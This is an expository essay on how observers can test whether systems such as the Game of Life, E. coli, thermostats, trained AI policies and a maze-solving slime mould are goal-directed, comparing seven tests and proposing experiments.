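Sometimes the data give no reason to prefer one boundary over another. Under the parity rule, a cell turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours are on, and every pattern eventually produces copies of itself. Doubrovinski looked for blocks of cells whose future is independent of the cells just around them, and proved that under this rule no block stands out from others of the same shape.

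### A chess player that needs more than an hour per move

The wrong timescale can hide a goal. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an example from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is on or off and changes according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it can play chess against itself. It might need about ten trillion cells, and if each were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

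Dennett suggests that a single chess move might take a few hundred thousand steps. At 60 steps a second, 300,000 steps take 83 minutes. An observer who watched for one minute would see small patterns colliding, which make up about 1% of a move. One who looked once a week would miss about 120 moves between looks, and might see only unrelated positions from different games.

The observer needs the right variables as well as the right timescale. A complete record of how many cells were on at each step probably wouldn't reveal that anything was playing chess. The observer has to work out which groups of cells represent which pieces and moves. The observer can then predict what trillions of cells will do by finding White's best move, though the prediction will be imperfect if the program plays badly or is damaged by stray debris.

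Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) noted in an earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* that very short and very long timescales are likely to hide the regularities their scores depend on. They hoped that the search for individuals would itself reveal the right timescale. They also expected organisms to change quickly compared with their surroundings. An observer who shares that expectation could overlook a slow agent in a fast environment.

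Timing also matters in real organisms. *Community First Theory* applied related measures to the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena* as groups of sister cells formed. Early on, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their sisters. In the middle phase, the futures of 27% depended almost entirely on their own states. Some of the coupling later returned. Whether each cell looked like a separate individual depended on when the observer looked. Amahury J. (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argues that researchers should specify the scale when they attribute agency to a system.

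### What makes a pattern real

Dennett argues that the chess player can exist outside the observer's mind even if it is visible in only one frame. He imagines a picture made of 900 black and white dots that form five thick bars, with some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the wrong dots takes fewer, unless too many are wrong. He holds that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

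The same standard can apply to goals. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 1,000 times and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Listing its choices takes 1,000 bits. Describing them as "it goes to the cheese, except on these trials" takes about 722 bits plus a short statement of the goal, if the reader knows where the cheese was each time. The saving is 0.278 bits per trial. This equals the mouse's MEG score of 0.19, which uses natural logarithms instead of bits.

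A utility function that rewards exactly what the mouse did is no shorter than a list of the mouse's choices, though it may look short if the observer names it "goal F". Dennett answers a similar trick in a footnote, where he points out that a system able to name every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures' full descriptions. Likewise, there are 2^1000 possible sequences of choices, so specifying one takes 1,000 bits.

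Simplicity priors, which give less weight to goals with longer descriptions, use the same idea. A description's length depends on the language it is written in, which is a weakness, but translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. If that number is 300, it could cancel the 278 bits saved over 1,000 trials. After 10,000 trials, the saving would be 2,780 bits, and the choice of language would matter much less. With a short record, the observers may have no way to settle their disagreement.

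A short description is evidence of order but not necessarily of purpose, so the observer still has to compare the goal-based explanation with a mechanical one. Several patterns can also be real at once. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown bets on a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to call either wrong. Similarly, the giant arrangement of cells can be both a computer and a chess player.

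### Relative but not arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, a stronger claim than their argument supports. A train's speed can be 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to a seated passenger. The speed depends on the frame, but it is fixed once the frame is specified. Physicists also have exact rules for converting between frames. Nobody has such rules for agency, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to define a frame formally and how to choose one. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice.

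An observer often has a reason to prefer one option to another, in which case the choice isn't arbitrary. For example, drawing a boundary around half a bacterium and a nearby drop of water would do little to help predict what either would do next. Other choices, such as the environment in Bourrat and Barron's relocation test, depend on the question. Someone repairing a thermostat has reason to treat it as a separate system, while someone predicting the design of next year's model has reason to include its designers. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively doesn't follow from the need for such choices.

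A verdict is robust if it survives changes of frame that leave the question the same. An observer could check this in four steps:

1. Before collecting data, list the reasonable boundaries, variables, candidate goals and timescales, with a reason for each.
2. Exclude frames in which neither a goal nor a mechanical rule predicts anything. Don't exclude a frame just because no goal works in it, since that would guarantee a positive result.
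3. Fit the explanations to one set of observations and test them on another, because a long enough list of goals will include some that fit by luck.
4. Report the whole range of results instead of the best score.

The size of Lee and McShea's persistence score for *E. coli* depends heavily on the timescale, but the bacterium tends to approach the chemical whether the timescale is half a second, one minute or ten minutes. The score is about 0.04 for half-second moves. If, as a simplification, the moves were independent and equally long and the channel had no end, the cell would finish closer to the chemical in about 67% of one-minute periods, for a score of 0.34. Over ten minutes, the figures would be about 92% and 0.83.

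The observer can't settle the question by counting how many frames agree, because almost every choice of variables and timescale misses the chess player. One frame that keeps predicting new moves is better evidence than a thousand in which nothing shows up. Doubrovinski similarly grades individuals by how wide a range of thresholds they persist over, without requiring them to appear at every threshold. For the chess player, the predictions should still work after small changes to the successful frame, such as moving the boundary by a few cells or recording every second move.

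An observer could read a brilliant chess game into random flickering by using a complicated enough code to translate cells into moves. The observer must therefore check that the code is much shorter than the list of moves it helps to predict, and that it keeps working on games the observer hasn't seen.

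## The same systems under every test

A verdict on a system depends on the choice of test as well as on the frame. The table covers seven systems and seven tests, which make 49 possible verdicts. Only nine come from published work, and these are marked P. D marks verdicts reached by applying a test's stated rule to what is known about the system. "Yes" means that the result counts toward agency. For internal evidence, a "yes" requires an internal state that stands for the goal, and the system must pursue something different when an experimenter changes that state. A question mark means that the studies behind the tests don't supply the measurements needed for a verdict, although research done for other purposes may.

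| System | Controlled variable | Persistence and plasticity | Relocation | Agent or device | MEG | Changed consequences | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No (D) | Yes, if it doesn't overshoot (D) | No (D) | Device, if it overshoots (D) | Yes, if it doesn't overshoot (D) | No (D) | No (D) |
| Thermostat | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | No (D) | Borderline (P) | Yes (D) | Only together with its designers (P) | Yes (D) |
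| *E. coli* | ? | Weakly (P) | Yes (P) | Probably a device (D) | Barely (D) | Probably not (D) | ? |
| Honeybee colony | ? | ? | Yes (P) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Lenia pattern | ? | ? | Yes, on an empty grid (D) | Device (D) | ? | Probably not (D) | No (D) |
| Trained policy that no longer learns | ? | ? | No (D) | Agent (P) | Yes (P) | Only together with its training (P) | ? |
| Language-model agent | ? | ? | No (D) | ? | Yes, for collecting useless keys (D) | ? | Partly (P) |

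The honeybee colony has the most question marks, but some would be easy to remove. To start Powers's test, an experimenter could cool a hive, measure whether the brood cools less than physics predicts, and check whether heat from the bees explains the difference.

The language-model agent has four question marks, although it is one of the easiest systems to experiment on. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) suggest in *Position* that this is because most evaluations of AI agents measure how well they perform, not the process behind their behaviour. They argue that researchers should study these agents as they would any other behaving system, by observing and disturbing them. *Modelling, Measuring and Intervening* describes a plan to put language models through increasingly strict behavioural tests and combine the results with probes.

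### Where the verdicts split

The ball scores well on only two tests, persistence and MEG, and both compare its behaviour with chance, which is an easy standard to beat. The tests that exclude the ball have stricter requirements, such as a sensor that an experimenter can block or a goal that predicts behaviour better than mechanics does. A high score for persistence or MEG is therefore a reason to look for a mechanical explanation, and it is much stronger evidence of goal-directedness if none can be found.

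The thermostat gets the same scores as the ball on those two tests, but it also has a stored target that an experimenter can change. This is clearer internal evidence of a goal than anyone has found in a language model. The thermostat on its own fails the test of changed consequences, because it can correct for a disturbance, such as an open window, but can't adapt to a new consequence, such as a heater that has started to cool the room.

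The tests give different results for a trained policy depending on whether they observe it under familiar conditions or change those conditions. AlphaGo's policy network does well on the test of Orseau and colleagues, and the best fixed policy in CliffWorld does well on that of MacDermott and colleagues, but Kenton and colleagues don't count such a policy as an agent once training has ended. These results are compatible because assuming that the policy plays to win predicts its moves well while the rules stay the same, but badly if winning moves start to lose.

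Which result matters more depends on what the observer wants to predict. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' rule, says that AI researchers usually set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. But this rule is strict enough to exclude a Go program that most of its opponents would call an agent.

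*E. coli*'s results are almost the opposite of the thermostat's. It scores low for its movements but clearly passes on relocation. The agent-or-device comparison probably classes it as a device. Suppose a cell spends half its time swimming toward more sugar, and tumbles in 30% of short intervals when the sugar is rising and 50% when it isn't. An agent trying to climb the gradient should keep swimming when the sugar is rising and tumble when it isn't. The cell therefore errs 30% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, but Orseau and colleagues' model of an agent allows only one error rate, which would be about 40%. A mechanical rule with a separate tumbling rate for each case fits better. Each interval adds only about 0.02 to the natural logarithm of the odds in the rule's favor, but the total would be decisive after a thousand intervals.

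Two studies also give some evidence about changed consequences. In Lee and McShea's recordings, the bacteria were attracted to a chemical that *E. coli* can't use as food. In *Motile and Chemotactic Minicells and Minicell-Driven Biohybrids Engineered for Active Cargo Delivery*, small cells produced by engineered *E. coli* drifted toward the same chemical at about a thousandth of a millimetre per second. The bacteria seem to follow whatever triggers their sensors, whether or not it feeds them. Neither study was designed to find out whether the cells would eventually stop, so we can say only that they probably wouldn't.

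### A slime mould in a maze

Unlike any of the seven systems, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has both a striking feat that looks purposeful and a detailed mechanical model of how it works. It has no nervous system. In its feeding stage, called a plasmodium, it is a single giant cell that spreads over a surface as a network of tubes. Fluid flows back and forth through the tubes, carrying nutrients and chemical signals.

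Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Intelligence*, reported that this organism can find the shortest path between two points in a maze. The plasmodium filled every corridor at the start, and the experimenters put food at two places. *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001) describes how the parts in dead ends then shrink, leaving a single tube along the shortest route between the food sources. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes the same result in a maze based on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where only the tubes on the shortest path were left after 12 hours.

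The result is useful to the organism because leaving little of its body in the corridors lets more of it cover the food, and a short, thick tube is the best way to exchange fluid between the two ends. Unlike a rat exploring a maze, the plasmodium begins in every corridor and withdraws from most of them. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, still classes this as navigation, because building a network and then improving the path resembles how autonomous machines plan routes.

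### The flow model

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, explain the result with one main assumption, that tubes thicken when more fluid flows through them and otherwise waste away. For each tube:

Q = D × (pressure difference between its ends) / L

rate of change of D = f(Q) − D

Q is the flow through a tube, L is the tube's length, and D is its conductivity, which increases with the fourth power of the tube's radius. The function f determines how strongly flow thickens a tube. Fluid enters the network at one food source and leaves at the other, and the total flow is fixed. Dead ends carry no flow, so they disappear quickly.

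The simplest version has f(Q) = Q. Dividing the second equation by D then gives:

growth rate of D = (pressure difference) / L − 1

Two tubes that connect the same two points have the same pressure difference, so the shorter one always has the higher growth rate. If their lengths are 1 and 1.1, each has a conductivity of 0.5, and the total flow is 1, the pressure difference is about 1.05. The shorter tube then grows by about 5% per unit of time and the longer one shrinks by about 5%. Eventually only the shorter tube is left, although no part of the model measures a route's length or compares routes.

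The simulated maze had two pairs of branches, one shorter and one longer in each pair, with length differences of 7% and 5%. With f(Q) = Q, the network always ended up on the shortest path, whatever the initial thickness of its tubes. Tero and colleagues also tried f(Q) = Q^μ with other values of μ. When μ was below 1, all four branches remained. When it was above 1, only one branch of each pair remained, and it could be the longer one if that branch started out thick enough.

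The assumption that flow thickens tubes therefore doesn't guarantee the shortest path by itself. Tero and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental evidence was only qualitative, which left them a lot of freedom in choosing the function f. *A revised model of fluid transport optimization in Physarum polycephalum* (2016) changes how flow controls the tubes and proves that, for a set of parallel tubes, the revised model finds efficient routes with a much wider range of functions, so the explanation depends less on the choice of f.

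The flow model can also explain why the organism sometimes keeps several routes. Plasmodia of the same size keep more connecting tubes when they get less food. Tero and colleagues suggest that with less food to cover, more of the body is available for connections, which increases the total flow. If f levels off at high flow, as it must if tubes have a maximum width, the model predicts that several routes will remain when the total flow is large. The hypothesis that the organism wants the shortest path doesn't predict this, though the hypothesis that it wants a reliable connection might.

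### Physarum under the seven tests

The slime mould counts as goal-directed under MEG. If the observer treats each pair of branches as a decision and a short route as the goal, a plasmodium that always keeps the shorter branch scores 0.69 per pair, or 1.39 for the two pairs in the simulated maze. A plasmodium that keeps the shorter branch 80% of the time scores 0.19 per pair. But the flow model with f(Q) = Q would also get the maximum score, so MEG can't distinguish between the two readings.

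Persistence depends on what counts as a move. If the goal is a network with the least total length and each lost tube counts as a move, every move brings the network closer to the goal. Random losses would do the same, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined. If a move is instead the choice between two branches, R is 0.5, and a plasmodium that always keeps the shorter branch has a persistence of 1. Plasticity is harder to apply because an organism that starts in every corridor has no single starting distance.

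The organism is also a candidate for having goals under the relocation test, because a plasmodium can live and feed in many places on the forest floor. The boundary between one candidate and another is less clear, because a piece cut from a plasmodium can survive alone and two plasmodia can fuse into one.

The comparison of agent and device favours the flow model. The flow model and the goal of a short path can both predict the final route, but only the flow model predicts that dead ends will disappear before the choice between longer and shorter routes is complete, and how thick each tube will be along the way. Orseau and colleagues also found that a mechanical explanation did better for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, though an observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The mechanical mixture scored 20.09 and the agent mixture 45.55, where lower is better. However,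 none of the agent mixture's four goals was about walls, which somewhat biased the comparison against classifying the triangle as an agent.

A flow model of the slime mould with an adjustable μ can fit a plasmodium that keeps the shortest route, a longer one or all of them, so fitting any one of these results is weaker evidence for the model. An observer could remove this flexibility by estimating μ in one maze and using the same value to predict the results in others.

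A good test of these predictions would be to start the longer tube wider than the shorter one. If μ is 1.2 and one route is 10% longer than the other, the longer tube survives if its initial conductivity is more than 1.1^6, or about 1.77, times that of the shorter one. Conductivity increases with the fourth power of a tube's width, so making the longer tube 16% wider is enough. If μ is 2, 5% is enough. An organism that still returned to the shorter route would contradict these versions of the model, although the version with μ = 1 would still fit.

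Powers's test gives no clear result. If something narrows the last remaining tube in the model, the fixed flow widens it again, which looks like correcting a disturbance. But the flow is both the signal that controls the tube's width and the process that the tube exists to support, so an experimenter can't block one without blocking the other. Lenia had the same problem. While two tubes are still competing and μ is above 1, a small disturbance may even grow, because the tube that gains flow thickens and then gains more.

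Cutting the last tube completely would be more informative. The flow model has no solution in this case, because its fixed flow has no path left. A living plasmodium might grow a new connection. Argentine ants did something comparable in the Tower of Hanoi maze, where they switched to the new shortest path after experimenters blocked the old one. But a new connection would mainly show that the model leaves out growth, which someone could add without mentioning a goal.

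Internal evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Tube widths reflect where fluid has been flowing, so they can help an observer predict which route will survive, but they don't show whether the organism represents the food, the route or anything else as a goal.

Whether slime molds pass the test of changed consequences is still unknown because, as *Thoughts from the forest floor* points out, researchers have never given the same individual the same maze twice. The maze experiments tested navigation, not learning, but slime molds can learn in other settings. According to Nautilus' *The Sublime Smarts of Slime Molds*, a plasmodium that repeatedly meets a new but harmless chemical gradually stops slowing down for it, and can pass this learned response to another plasmodium by fusing with it.

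### An experiment to separate the readings

Making the shorter route unpleasant wouldn't be enough. The organism avoids light, so it might abandon a brightly lit corridor, but the flow model could reproduce that behavior if its tubes wasted away faster in the light. The experimenter needs a consequence that comes later and doesn't act on the tubes directly.

One possible experiment has three stages:

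1. Training: connect two food sources by a short and a long route, but open only one route at a time. Supply rich food after runs on the long route and poor food after runs on the short one. Mark each route with its own harmless chemical so that the organism can tell them apart. For a control group, vary the food independently of the route.
2. First test: spread each plasmodium evenly over a fresh maze with both routes open and the same neutral food at both ends. See which route survives.
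3. Second test: away from the maze, pair the rich food with something harmful until the plasmodium avoids it. Then repeat the first test without further training.

The three explanations to separate are flow alone, a learned attraction to the long route's chemical, and pursuit of the food that the route used to bring:

| Explanation | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Flow alone | Short route | Short route |
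| Learned attraction to the chemical | Long route | Long route |
| Pursuit of the food | Long route | Short route |

The second test serves the same purpose as spoiling the sugar pellets in the rat experiments. Reversing the roles of the two chemicals for half the plasmodia would rule out a simple preference for one of them.

A plasmodium that chose the short route throughout might be unable to learn this task. The result would favour an explanation by flow alone only if the same plasmodia had learned something about the two chemicals in an easier task. Even the last pattern in the table wouldn't show that the flow model is wrong about the tubes, because the plasmodium might pursue food by changing where it pumps fluid, and the flow would then shape the network as before. The experimenter should therefore record the flow too. If the flow still predicts the width of every tube, the flow model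 describes how the organism pursues its goal, and the remaining question is what controls the pumping.

### What each test needs

The slime mould has no face, limbs or brain, and during the maze experiment it mostly shrinks. That makes it a useful guide to which tests carry over to systems unlike people. None of the seven strictly requires movement through space. Lee and McShea's measures come closest, but they need only some quantity that can move toward or away from a target, such as a temperature or the level of a hormone. The other requirements vary more:

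| Test | A known goal? | A known history? | A way to inform the system of a change? | Labelled internal states? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | A guess, which the test checks | No | No | No | A sensor that can be blocked |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, and where it is | No | No | No | The result expected by chance |
| Relocation | No, it assumes survival and reproduction | No | No | No | The system's normal environment |
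| Agent or device | A list of candidates | No | No | No | A list of mechanical rules |
| MEG | A utility function or a target variable | No | No | No | A way to try other policies in the same environment |
| Changed consequences | No, but the goal must be among the measured variables | Only if its makers count as part of the system | Yes | No | Control over how variables affect one another |
| Internal evidence | Usually | No | No | Yes, for probes | Access to the inside |

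Powers's test is probably the most practical of these for an organism that nobody has studied before. If a guess is wrong, the experimenter only has to run another trial, and the test doesn't require knowing the organism's ancestry or communicating with it. Lee and McShea's measures become useful later, once there is good evidence of what the organism is heading for. The relocation test doesn't provide much information, though it needs little equipment.

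The test of changed consequences can reveal more than the others, but it is also the most demanding. The observer has to make sure that the system learns of the change, and also has to label some variables as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism. The same mouse in the same grid counts as an agent in a model that includes these labels, but not in an equivalent model that omits them.

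Each test also has its own typical errors:

| Test | Likeliest false positive | Likeliest false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | A ball, if the observer leaves the bowl out of the prediction and skips the sensor step | A system that controls something nobody thought to disturb |
| Persistence and plasticity | A ball rolling through honey | A system heading for a goal the observer hasn't identified |
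| Relocation | A pattern that rebuilds itself but pursues nothing else | A torpedo or other machine that doesn't maintain itself |
| Agent or device | A device whose rule is missing from the observer's list | An agent whose goal is missing from the list |
| MEG | A ball or another simple device that reliably beats chance | An agent looking for something that isn't there |
| Changed consequences | A chair, if its carpenter counts as part of the system | An agent that hasn't noticed the change |
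| Internal evidence | A predictor with an accurate model of the world but no goal | An agent whose goal has no label, such as the keys in the maze |

The slime mould could easily have become a false positive of the agent-or-device comparison. In 2000, an observer without a flow model would have had to compare "it connects its food by the shortest path" with a long list of which tubes shrank in which maze. The comparison would have clearly favoured the goal. By 2007, two short equations could predict the same route and much of the process that produced it, although the organism had not changed.
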